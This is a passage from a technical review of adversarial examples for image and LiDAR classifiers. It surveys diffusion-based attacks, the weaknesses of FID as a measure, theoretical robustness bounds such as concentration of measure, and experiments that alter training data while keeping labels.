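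Dai, Liang and Xiao introduced this form of guidance in *AdvDiff* (2023). After each ordinary denoising step, their attack adds a small multiple of the classifier's gradient. It then uses the gradient at the finished image to shift the starting noise, and can then repeat the whole process. It keeps an image only if f returns y′. The attack does not require retraining the generator. Dai and colleagues used separate diffusion models for MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs, and attacked two small digit classifiers and two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and WideResNet50-2.

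They argue that a GAN is poorly suited to this attack because it is trained only on normally distributed latent codes, and a search moves the code away from that distribution. They say their own images follow the data distribution for class y but lie on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. If that were exactly true, the attack would be a version of the test set attack that uses generated images.

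Their formal definition doesn't test this, because it has no oracle. An image counts as adversarial if f's answer differs from the class the attacker requested, whatever the picture shows. Dai and colleagues point out that a high attack rate can include images that have turned into the target class, and they also use image quality as a check.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, later ran the released AdvDiff code and measured how often each target network misclassified the generated images. Error rates ranged from 11.4% to 23.2% for four networks on ImageNet, and from 12.8% to 19.2% for four networks on NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by setting. With the attack parameters used, the NICO++ attack images were about as hard as real ones, since the same four networks misclassify 14.0% to 17.5% of ordinary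 held-out photographs.

### Errors bought with the label

Yu and colleagues wanted images that cause errors and still show the intended class, a property they call conformity. Their method, RiskyDiff, uses Stable-unCLIP, a diffusion model that takes both a text and an image embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises content, here produced by CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. For each class, they fit a normal distribution to the embeddings of real validation images and draw new embeddings from it. A small network trained on the classifier's real mistakes keeps the embeddings that look likely to cause an error. Denoising then follows the gradient of

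S = loss(f(x), y) + λ · match(x, y)

where the loss is large when f is far from answering y, and the match is CLIP's score for the picture against the class name.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on NICO++ as the guidance scale rose, with λ fixed at 0.0001. FID is a distance between two sets of images, and a low value means they are similar. Yu and colleagues measured it against real photographs that the network misclassifies.

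| Guidance scale s | Images misclassified (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 40.2 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 58.8 | 18.4 |
| 50 | 73.8 | 20.3 |

The first row is close to the control missing from the GAN attack, an error rate on generated images without a search. With almost no guidance, the network misclassified 6.9% of the generated images, compared with 17.1% of real held-out photographs, even though the method had already selected embeddings likely to cause mistakes. In terms of the earlier split, moving from real to generated images lowered the error by about 10 percentage points, and guidance at scale 10 then raised it by about 33.

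The attack images also transferred poorly on this dataset. Three other networks misclassified only 6.4% to 12.7% of the images made against the ResNet-50 at scale 10, again less than their error on real photographs. As with the GAN images, this is evidence against a shift that affects every network. On ImageNet, however, three other networks each misclassified about 40% of the images, so the result may not hold for datasets with many similar classes.

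Above a scale of 20, Yu and colleagues found many more images that no longer showed the intended class. An aeroplane, for example, looked strange and lost its recognisable features. Raising λ instead lowered the error rate. With s fixed at 10, it fell from 41.3% without the matching term to 27.5% at λ = 0.01 and 15.9% at λ = 0.1. Many of the original "errors" may have been pictures of something else, or the matching term may have removed odd but valid pictures along with the wrong ones, leaving only easy examples. Only human labels could distinguish these explanations, and Yu and colleagues report their own inspection of images but no rate of valid labels.

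An indirect check is to add the images to the training data, which should help if they keep their class. One network's accuracy on NICO++ was 82.5% without generated images, 77.9% with AdvDiff images added, and 85.9% with RiskyDiff images added. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong labels. That seems plausible, but poor or unrepresentative images could also lower accuracy.

### NatADiff and hidden norm-bounded examples

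Collins and colleagues think that plain guidance often fails to produce unrestricted examples. They generated images from the same noise with and without AdvDiff's guidance and found that the two were nearly identical, differing by only a norm-bounded perturbation. They hypothesize that the generator keeps the image close to ordinary photographs while the classifier's gradient pushes it toward the nearest point where the classification changes. For a classifier without adversarial training, that point is usually a tiny pixel change away.

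If they are right, an attack of this kind provides little evidence about how classifiers handle new kinds of pictures. The classifier would be correct on the picture the generator would have drawn without the attack, and the error would come from a small pattern added to it.

NatADiff is designed to avoid such patterns. At each step, it estimates the finished image, makes several transformed copies, such as rotated or cropped ones, and averages the classifier's outputs over them before taking the gradient. Norm-bounded perturbations are fragile under these transformations, so their effect on the gradient tends to average out. In early trials, the improved gradient alone didn't lead to natural-looking errors, possibly because it pushed images away from realistic ones.

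The paper therefore adds *boundary guidance*, which steers the generator with a prompt naming both the true class and the wrong one. The idea comes from real photographs that classifiers get wrong, which often contain features associated with another class. For example, a classifier that recognises sharks partly by the sea around them may fail on a shark lying on sand. In the paper's experiments, images made with boundary guidance fooled the attacked network about as often as those of earlier methods, and fooled other networks much more often. They also resembled real misclassified photographs more closely than images made with AdvDiff's guidance did.

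Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, independently measured the transfer by testing eleven other networks on NatADiff images made against one network. Average accuracy was 34.3%, compared with 89.4% on a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Accuracy ranged only from 30.1% to 38.2%, even though the eleven included several quite different designs. Four adversarially trained networks did no better, at 34.5%.

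Covariate shift would make many networks fail at similar rates, as they do here, whereas most errors on the GAN images were specific to one network. But wrong labels would have the same effect. If a prompt for "shark and sandbar" produces a picture of a sandbar, or one that shows both equally, every competent network's prediction will differ from the label "shark". Chen and colleagues did not have people label the images. Their results show that NatADiff finds something many networks have in common, which could be a weakness or a reasonable reading of the picture.

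### Rebuilding real photographs

An attacker who starts from a real, labeled photograph and changes it only slightly can hope to keep its label. In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) convert a photograph into the compressed form that Stable Diffusion 2.0 uses, carry it to step 20 of 50 on the way to noise, and add a perturbation there. They then denoise it and adjust the perturbation to raise a surrogate classifier's loss, with a penalty for visible change. This adjustment ordinarily requires storing every intermediate step. Their denoising process is exactly reversible, so the computer can recompute those steps instead, which cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

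They attacked the same 1,000 photographs through four surrogates in turn. The surrogates misclassified 96% to 98% of the altered images. Other networks misclassified 62.7% on average when the surrogate was a ResNet-50, and 43.0% when it was Inception-v3, an older network. Both averages include the roughly 11% of images that were misclassified before any attack. The attacks transferred better between similar networks. Images made against the ResNet-50 fooled two other convolutional networks around 80% of the time and DeiT-B, a transformer, 51% of the time. This pattern suggests that the attacks exploit quirks shared by related designs more than they produce images that are strange to every network.

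IDATA changes only the low-frequency part of the compressed image, which carries broad shapes rather than fine texture. Pan and colleagues say that this improves transfer, but in their own comparison, adding the restriction lowered average success from 67.1% to 64.4%. It also reduced visible distortion.

Chen and colleagues attack without a surrogate. Their method needs only the probabilities that the victim returns, and works as follows.

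1. Carry a photograph part of the way to noise, over the last 5 of 20 steps.
2. Try small random changes to the compressed image and see how the victim's probabilities respond. With a change u of size η, the response [S(x + ηu) − S(x)]/η shows how strongly u favours a wrong answer.
3. Average the changes, weighted by their responses, to estimate the gradient that the attacker cannot compute, and move a little that way.
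4. Remove some noise under the original class name, and repeat.

With a limit of 360 queries per photograph, the best version cut average accuracy over the eleven networks to 21.3%. With a limit of 720, accuracy fell to 12.1% on the eleven networks and 9.6% on the four adversarially trained networks. For the eleven networks, FID was 59.4 at the lower limit and 59.6 at the higher one, close to the 57.8 of the untouched photographs.

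Stable Diffusion learned from a large collection of web images, not from ImageNet, so rebuilding a photograph with it might itself confuse a classifier. One comparison by Chen and colleagues helps to separate this effect from that of the search. They ran the process with a push towards the victim's second-choice class but did not search the compressed image. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.2% for a ResNet-50 and from 93.7% to 88.8% for a transformer called ViT-B. The search alone brought accuracy down to 20.8% and 24.0%. Rebuilding therefore accounts for at most 7.5 and 4.9 points of the lost accuracy, and the search for nearly all the rest.

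The paper also includes a toy problem with three overlapping clouds of points in a plane, where the ideal denoising direction is known exactly. The query-based search fooled the victim in only 10% of runs, because each denoising step pulled the point back towards its own class. Adding a push towards the runner-up class raised this to 100%. But the paper counts any change in the victim's answer as a success, and the new answer may be correct, since a point pushed far enough towards another cloud belongs to that cloud.

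### Laser scans with a matched control

Self-driving cars map their surroundings with LiDAR sensors, which measure distances with laser pulses. A scan can be represented as an image in which each pixel holds a distance. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (Bouras, Makris and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks that label every pixel of such an image with a class such as road, car or building. A diffusion model generates a scan to match a label map from a real scene, and guidance during the second half of the denoising steps raises the labelling network's loss.

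Each attack scan has a control made from the same map and starting noise, with the guidance switched off. The usual score, mean intersection over union, divides the number of pixels that both the network and the map assign to a class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, then averages over classes. On the unguided scans, the attacked network, CENet, scored 9.19 out of 100 and a second network, RangeNet++, scored 18.91, both lower than their scores on real scans.

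Unlike in the experiments with photographs, the generator here creates a shift that matters before any attack begins. Part of the drop in score may come from poor generation, since a car can be where the map places it and still be badly drawn. But RangeNet++ scored twice as high on the same scans, so poor generation can't easily explain all of CENet's drop.

The table gives each network's further loss as a percentage of its score on the control scans. FRID is the range-image equivalent of FID, measured against real scans. SegPGD is a norm-bounded attack, which Bouras and colleagues applied to the finished control scans.

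| Scans | CENet's loss (%) | RangeNet++'s loss (%) | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0 | 106.9 |
| Guided, s = 3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 98.6 |
| Guided, s = 6 | 46.8 | 40.1 | 108.6 |
| Guided, s = 10 | 64.2 | 58.4 | 136.1 |
| SegPGD, bound 0.004 | 53.3 | 21.7 | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, bound 0.016 | 91.6 | 60.0 | 107.8 |

Stronger guidance eventually moved the scans away from real ones, and both networks got worse together. Starting the guidance earlier had a similar effect. At s = 6, starting after a quarter of the steps instead of half increased the drop in RangeNet++'s score from 40.1% to 51.2% and raised FRID from 108.6 to 123.2. At a similar drop for CENet, guided scans also transferred much better than scans from the weaker norm-bounded attack. These results are consistent with a shift that affects both networks. But at s = 3, both had already lost about a fifth of their scores while FRID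 had improved, so distance from real data, as FRID measures it, cannot be the whole cause. Nobody checked whether the guided scans still matched their label maps.

### What FID leaves out

To compute FID, researchers pass two sets of images through a trained network and record its internal features. They summarise each set by the mean m and covariance matrix C of those features, and compare the summaries:

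FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

For a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. One image has no spread, so the formula applies only to sets of images.

A low FID doesn't show that the members of a set are typical. Suppose a feature equals −1 for half of all real images and +1 for the other half, while for attack images it equals 0 for half, −√2 for a quarter and +√2 for a quarter. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so FID is 0, even though no attack image shares a value with any real image.

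FID also changes little when only a few images are unusual. If a feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one image in a hundred comes from a copy of that distribution shifted by 3, FID is about 0.003. If every image were shifted, FID would be 9. The images that a classifier gets wrong under the training distribution may well be a small group of this kind.

The experiments show the same insensitivity. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit on changes to the compressed image from 0.02 to 0.1, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 22.4%, but FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9. In the LiDAR table, SegPGD cut CENet's score by over 90% but changed FRID by only 0.9. That FRID was computed with features from RangeNet++, which itself lost 60% of its score, so a network's features can look nearly unchanged on average even when the attack fools the network.

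Scores also depend on the reference set, so those reported by Yu and colleagues cannot be compared with those reported by Chen and colleagues. Yu and colleagues compare attack images with a network's real mistakes, so a low score means the two sets of failures look alike. Chen and colleagues use fixed statistics for natural images, against which 1,000 genuine photographs score 57.8.

### A model in place of human labelers

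The success rates for the GAN attacks exclude images that people rejected, but most of those for diffusion attacks do not. Pan and colleagues rely on a network's measure of visual similarity, and Yu and colleagues rely on CLIP to keep the class unchanged.

If a model g replaces the oracle o, the experiment counts the images on which two models disagree, { x : g(x) ≠ f(x) }, instead of the errors of f, { x : o(x) ≠ f(x) }. Collins and colleagues note that separate classifiers often learn the same misleading cues, because those cues go with the same labels in different datasets. If both f and g rely on water to recognize sharks, g will reject a clear image of a shark on sand, and the count will miss a real weakness in f. The model g may also accept an image of empty sea as a shark.

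A matching score such as CLIP's also tends to be higher for pictures that look like standard examples of their class. Filtering by this score therefore removes unusual images, even ones that people could label. The remaining images look typical partly because the filter selected them, so they are poor evidence that a classifier's errors lie among typical images.

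## Mathematical results on robustness and the input distribution

Nearly all theorems on robustness concern norm-bounded attacks. These theorems are still relevant to the covariate shift explanation, because a norm-bounded attack is equivalent to a shift of limited size in the input distribution.

### The norm bound as a limit on the shift

Consider two attackers. One may move each input by at most ε and picks the move that does the most harm. The other leaves individual inputs alone and replaces the training distribution P with a different distribution Q. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that both can cause exactly the same error if Q has to stay within a transport distance of ε from P:

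average over P of max { loss(f(x′), y) : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε } = max { average over Q of loss(f(x′), y) : W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε }

The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and y is the label. The transport distance W∞ between P and Q is the longest move between paired inputs, one from P and one from Q, with the pairs chosen to make that longest move as short as possible. Inputs are paired only within the same class, so each input keeps its label and the classes keep their proportions.

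The proof first shows that if an attacker moves every input by at most ε, the moved inputs form a distribution within ε of P. Conversely, any Q within ε of P can be paired with P so that no input moves more than ε, and a norm-bounded attacker can produce Q by moving inputs according to that pairing. Staib and Jegelka published an earlier version of the result, but assumed that one well-behaved function maps every input to the worst point near it. That isn't always true, so Pydi and Jog let the attacker choose moves at random.

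The change in the input distribution is a covariate shift only if the altered inputs keep their true labels, which is usually a safe assumption for tiny changes to photographs.

Removing the norm bound removes the limit on Q. For each class, the attacker can put all of that class's probability on a single image that people assign to the class but the classifier does not. If every class has such an image, the worst-case error is 100%, regardless of the training distribution P. P then matters only because it shaped the classifier and may guide the attacker's search.

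Transport distance and the ratio Q(x)/P(x) measure a shift differently. A norm-bounded attack moves images only slightly, but it can produce images that have zero probability under P, where the ratio is undefined. The test set attack, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting one misclassified test image, uses no new images, but its transport distance is large because almost all the probability must move to that one image. An unrestricted attack may reweight known inputs, move them out of the support of P, or do both. Liang (2022) draws the same contrast between these two kinds of shift in *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts*.

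There is also a guarantee for shifts that move a few inputs a long way. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) limits the average move, μ, instead of the longest one. For any radius R,

err(Q) ≤ err_R(P) + μ/R

where err_R(P) is the error under a norm-bounded attack of radius R. The reasoning is short. If the average move is μ, at most a share μ/R of the inputs can move farther than R, and the norm-bounded error already covers the rest. A classifier with a norm-bounded error of 20% at radius 1 would have an error of at most 30% after a shift with an average move of 0.1. Once the average move reaches R, however, the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing. With the certified radius of 0.1 that Song and colleagues attacked, even sliding every MNIST digit sideways by one pixel would be too large a shift for the guarantee.

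### Ding's example

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) studies how robust a model can be when it is trained and tested on the same distribution. It compares the lowest possible clean error with the robust error of the classifier that achieves that clean error.

Applying an invertible map T to every input doesn't change the lowest possible clean error, because a classifier can undo T and then answer as before. But T can change the distances between inputs, so the robust error may change.

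In a simple example, inputs are distributed uniformly over the unit cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. The true label is 1 if the first pixel exceeds 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A classifier that follows this rule has no clean error. With an L∞ bound of ε, an attacker can push an input across the boundary only if its first pixel is within ε of 1/2, so the robust error is 2ε, or about 6% at ε = 8/255. Rescaling every pixel value to the range from 1/4 to 3/4 is a covariate shift, because it changes the input distribution but not the labelling rule. The clean error stays at zero, but twice as many inputs lie within ε of the boundary, so the robust error rises to about 12.5%.

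The example that Ding and colleagues give is much more extreme. It starts with the same one-pixel rule, then remaps the inputs so that the label depends on whether the sum of all d pixels exceeds d/2. The clean error is still zero, but the robust error is now at least

1 − 1/(4dε²)

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072, and with ε = 8/255 the bound is about 92%. An attacker who adds ε to every pixel value changes the sum by about 96, while the sum for random images has a standard deviation of 16. The attacker can therefore move nearly every image across the boundary, so the true figure is much closer to 100%.

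The calculation requires the remapped pixels to still behave like independent, uniform pixels. If they are exactly uniform, the remapping leaves the distribution of images unchanged and alters only the rule that connects images to labels, so it is not a covariate shift. The calculation shows that robustness depends on how the classes are arranged among the inputs, which clean accuracy does not measure. The experiments by Ding and colleagues are closer to a covariate shift because they alter real images and keep their labels.

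### Concentration of measure

In a space with many dimensions, even a small region can be close to most of the other points. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a version for the uniform cube. If a region holds a share a of the cube, the share of points within Euclidean distance r of it is at least

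Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + √(2π) · r)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For a region that fills 1% of the cube, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With r = 1, the sum in the brackets is 0.18, so at least 57% of all points are within distance 1 of the region. With r = 2, at least 99.6% are within distance 2.

A step of 1 is small compared with the distance between two random points in 3,072 dimensions, which is about 22.6. That distance is large because many small differences add up. Along any single direction, the points' standard deviation is only about 0.29, so a step of 1 covers about 3.5 standard deviations. If the region contains the 1% of images with the smallest pixel sums, a step of 1 reaches it from about 87% of the cube. By the inequality, the figure is at least 57% for any region of the same volume.

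The guarantee depends heavily on the norm. For L∞ attacks at the usual bound of 8/255, the same inequality guarantees only that at least 1.2% of points are within reach of a region holding 1% of them. Shafahi and colleagues say the guarantee is weak because some regions in the cube do expand almost this slowly, not because their proof is flawed.

Ding and colleagues apply the theorem to ten equally large classes that fill the cube. Even against a classifier with perfect clean accuracy, an attacker who can move inputs a Euclidean distance of 0.5 succeeds on at least 94% of them. For any one class, the other nine hold 90% of the cube, and all but about 0.6% of the cube lies in or within 0.5 of those nine. Since each class is a tenth of the cube, about 6% of the class is out of the attacker's reach.

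### Crossing the boundary without causing an error

The classifier in that example never gives a wrong answer. When an attacker moves an input from one class into another, the classifier correctly changes its answer. The attack counts as a success only because the calculation compares the new answer with the old label.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in use. With x for the original input and x′ for the altered one, they are:

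- Error region: f(x′) ≠ o(x′)
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ o(x)
- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The definitions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and the change is too small to alter the true label. Otherwise they can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" only if every bit on a certain list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 5 bits and the learned rule lists 100. Starting from a random input, an attacker needs to flip about 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's prediction, but never more than 6 to produce an input that the learned rule gets wrong. In most cases, the attacker causes the error by changing the true answer to "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no".

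The corrupted-instance definition can also make errors look unavoidable when they are not. Pydi and Jog show that every classifier must fail if inputs from different classes lie within 2ε of each other. If a 3 and an 8 are that close, an attacker can move both to the same picture halfway between them. The classifier has to give that picture one label, so the definition counts an error for at least one of the originals. But people would call the picture a 3, an 8 or neither, and it can't be a valid example of both.

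For unrestricted attacks, only the error-region definition makes sense, because there may be no original input. The error region is then the set Aᵤ. This set is empty for a perfect classifier, however concentrated the distribution is, so concentration can matter only through the errors a classifier still makes.

The theorem for imperfect classifiers concerns the error region, which is the set of inputs the classifier gets wrong. A norm-bounded attack can cause an error on any input close enough to this region. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* that the error under attack is therefore at least the smallest probability such a neighbourhood can have, given the probability of the error region itself. Diochnos and colleagues calculate the effect for strings of random bits. With 10,000 bits, an attacker who may flip about 117 of them can raise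 the error of any classifier from 1% to at least 50%, although two random strings differ in about 5,000 places.

### Why a search from a random code need not go far

An unrestricted attacker doesn't need an error to be close to a given image. But the attacks on GANs start their search at a random latent code, and concentration of measure helps explain why they succeed so often.

Suppose a generator produces images of one class from codes that follow a standard normal distribution. Let e be the share of codes whose images people assign to that class and the classifier does not. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state the relevant inequality for normal distributions, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s. The share of codes within Euclidean distance r of an error is at least

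Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + r)

If the error rate e is 1%, at least half of all codes are within a distance of 2.33 of one that produces an error. If e is one in a million, at least half are within 4.75, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only about doubles this distance. For comparison, two random codes of 128 numbers each are typically about 16 apart.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, point out that bounds on changes to the code need no assumption about how smoothly the generator turns codes into images. The attacker chooses the normal distribution, so that isn't in doubt either. This result therefore fits Song's attack best of all the results on concentration. It shows how a search could often succeed even if the classifier rarely fails on random generated images, though it doesn't guarantee that the search will find the nearby error. This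 explanation can hold even if the generated images are like the training data.

### Errors on the training distribution itself

In a theoretical study, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested an attack with no norm bound on inputs whose correct labels are never in doubt. Their paper *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*, describes networks trained to classify points from two spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. Each input is a random point on one of the spheres, and its label is the sphere it comes from.

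The attack changes a point step by step to raise the network's loss, and after each step it rescales the point back onto its original sphere. The point therefore keeps its true label and stays in the support of the training distribution. Its probability density on the sphere also stays the same, because the distribution is uniform on each sphere.

A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The attack still found errors, and unfamiliar inputs can't explain them. The errors were an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

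Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n. With n = 500, this limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for a rate of one in ten million. Networks of very different designs came close to the limit, so their errors were about as far from typical points as their error rates allowed.

The errors were avoidable, however. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, reached a perfect solution when it received new training points at every step. With only a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million random samples, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range required for perfect accuracy, and the attack succeeded. The errors in this task result from limited training, and the geometry of the spheres explains why they are close to typical points.

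### Limits for every classifier

Fawzi and colleagues tried to extend such limits to images. They assume that a generator produces the real images from normally distributed codes, and that it is smooth: moving a code by a distance t changes the image by at most L · t. If no predicted class covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose prediction an attacker can change by moving them a distance η is at least

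1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L, this is 83%. With codes of 128 numbers and suitable scaling, a typical image has a norm of at least 11, so a change of 2L is small if L is about 1.

The bound counts any change of prediction and holds for any classifier, including a person. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes to images can fool people, or no smooth generator with many latent dimensions describes natural images. Since people seem fairly robust to small changes, the theorem is arguably better evidence about images than about classifiers.

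They also compare attacks that must stay among the images the generator can make with attacks that may leave them. Suppose a classifier replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce and labels that image. If an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance r, the nearest generated image is at most r from the altered input, because x is itself a generated image, and so at most 2r from x. To change the label, an attacker who may leave the generated images must therefore move x at least half as far as one who must stay among them. The argument offers little against unrestricted attacks, because the generated image nearest to a distant input may not have the same label as that input.

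Shafahi and colleagues instead limit how densely a class may fill the pixel cube. Let U be the highest density of the class, where a uniform distribution over the whole cube has density 1. If the classifier assigns the class to at most half of the cube, a random image of that class is misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a different prediction with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

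With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is over 99.9%. But if a class is uniform over a slightly smaller cube, with sides of 0.9, then U is about 10¹⁴⁰ in 3,072 dimensions, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε is about 7. The class may still be vulnerable to smaller perturbations, but the theorem can't show it.

The paper also separates the effect of the number of pixels from that of the spread of the data. Replacing every MNIST pixel with a block of four identical pixels doubles all Euclidean distances and the best robustness that any classifier can achieve, so this limit stays the same relative to the Euclidean norm of the images. Ordinary networks, however, became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained ones followed the predicted scaling. This suggests that training, rather than the geometry of the data, can cause the loss of robustness that Malekzadeh Goradel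 and colleagues observed at higher resolutions.

### Data packed into small regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, start from the apparent conflict between these limits and human vision. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data occupy a very small part of the input space. More exactly, if a classifier's error under Euclidean perturbations of size ε is at most δ, then for at least one class, a share 1 − δ of the images lies in a set whose volume is at most

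C · exp(−nε)

where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. They call such data "concentrated". The word has nearly the opposite meaning here from its use in concentration of measure, where the danger is that the neighbourhood of any sizeable region spreads over almost all the data.

Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require that few images of one class lie within 2ε of the region occupied by another. Under both conditions, a robust classifier exists. It assigns a class's label to every input within ε of that class's region and handles separately the few places where regions come too close.

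Their example responds directly to Shafahi and colleagues. It places one class around a point on a high-dimensional sphere, with distances from the point spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and distributes the other class uniformly over the rest of the sphere. An attacker with a bound of 0.01 can push only the outer tenth of the first class across the boundary. Almost all of the second class is too far away to be pushed across, so the total error is about 5% if the classes are equally common. The density is infinite at the central point, which makes Shafahi and colleagues' pessimistic bound vacuous. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data.

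Low-dimensional structure can have a similar effect. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) fitted statistical models to MNIST zeros and sixes and attacked the best possible classifier for each model. For one example digit, the Euclidean change needed to cause an error fell from 22.6 with one latent dimension to 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred.

All of these positive results cover only norm-bounded perturbations. The guarantee for Pal and colleagues' classifier holds only within ε of the regions where the data lie. If no stop sign in the training distribution has an unusual typeface, the theorem does not constrain the classifier's answer for one that does. A classifier without unrestricted adversarial examples exists, since the oracle is one, but it is difficult to learn from samples of P. Theorists who allow unlimited shifts usually let the classifier abstain.

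### How real images compare

Real images don't fill the pixel cube uniformly. Their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, whereas almost every random grid of pixels looks like static. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem makes an unrealistic assumption. On MNIST digits with every pixel rounded to black or white, a certified defence limited the robust error to 3%.

The smooth-generator assumption is also doubtful. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) argues that it requires different classes to be close together in the latent space, which doesn't suit images whose classes form separate, low-dimensional groups. This objection doesn't affect the calculation for a GAN attacker's codes, because that calculation isn't about real images.

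Researchers can partly measure whether concentration of measure limits robustness on real images. They look for a region that contains at least a chosen share of the images but has as few other images as possible near it. If they find one, a classifier could in principle make all its errors there and remain robust elsewhere. Gilmer and colleagues found such a region for MNIST, containing 1% of the images at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Unlike on the spheres, the errors were much closer than they had to be for this data.

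Mahloujifar and colleagues developed the first general way to estimate the limit from samples, and Prescott and colleagues improved it by searching among half-spaces (regions on one side of a flat boundary). For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ bound of 8/255, Prescott and colleagues found that concentration of measure alone would allow a robust accuracy above 93%. The standard adversarially trained network cited by Ding and colleagues reached 45.8%, so concentration explains little of its vulnerability.

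These estimates ignore the labels. A half-space might contain the darkest images of every class, for example, and there is no reason to expect a real classifier to make all its mistakes on those. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that any realistic limit has to take labels into account. The limit for classifiers that people can train may be well below 93%, even if the distribution of images does not impose that lower limit.

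## Experiments that change the images and keep the labels

For CIFAR-10, the distribution of images alone would allow a robust accuracy above 93%, but adversarial training reaches only about half of that. Researchers can look for other factors by altering every image in a dataset while keeping its label correct. If they train and test a new model on the altered images, the distribution doesn't shift between training and testing, so any change in robustness has to come from the data. This is evidence for the data sense of "depends on the input distribution". If they keep the old model and alter only its test images, they measure how it responds to covariate shift, which is evidence for the shift sense.

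### Smoothing digits and saturating photographs

The best networks classify unmodified MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs almost equally well, but adversarial training makes them far more robust on the digits, even with a much larger norm bound. To study this difference, Ding and colleagues altered the images and retrained networks on them. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, while CIFAR-10 pixels take values across the whole range, so they made the digits greyer and pushed the photographs' pixel values towards the extremes.

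They smoothed the digits with

x̃ = max(x, blurₛ(x))

where blurₛ replaces each pixel with the average of an s-by-s square around it, and the maximum applies pixel by pixel. White strokes stay white but gain grey edges. In another version, they rounded every pixel to black or white.

They saturated the photographs with

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

applied to each colour value. At p = 2 nothing changes. Higher levels push values towards 0 or 1, and lower ones pull them towards the middle. For example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4, 0.91 at p = 16 and 1 when p is infinite.

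They trained two networks on each version of the data, one normally and one adversarially. They then attacked the second network with PGD, using an L∞ bound of 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for photographs. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
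| MNIST, smoothed, s = 5 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, p infinite | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

Robust accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on the most heavily smoothed digits than on the rounded ones, while clean accuracy with ordinary training stayed near 99%. Saturating the photographs to level 16 raised robust accuracy by 36 points and lowered an ordinary network's clean accuracy by only about 2 points. At that level, PGD could change the adversarially trained network's answer on only 1.6% of test images. Nearly all the network's remaining errors were on images it already got wrong before the attack.

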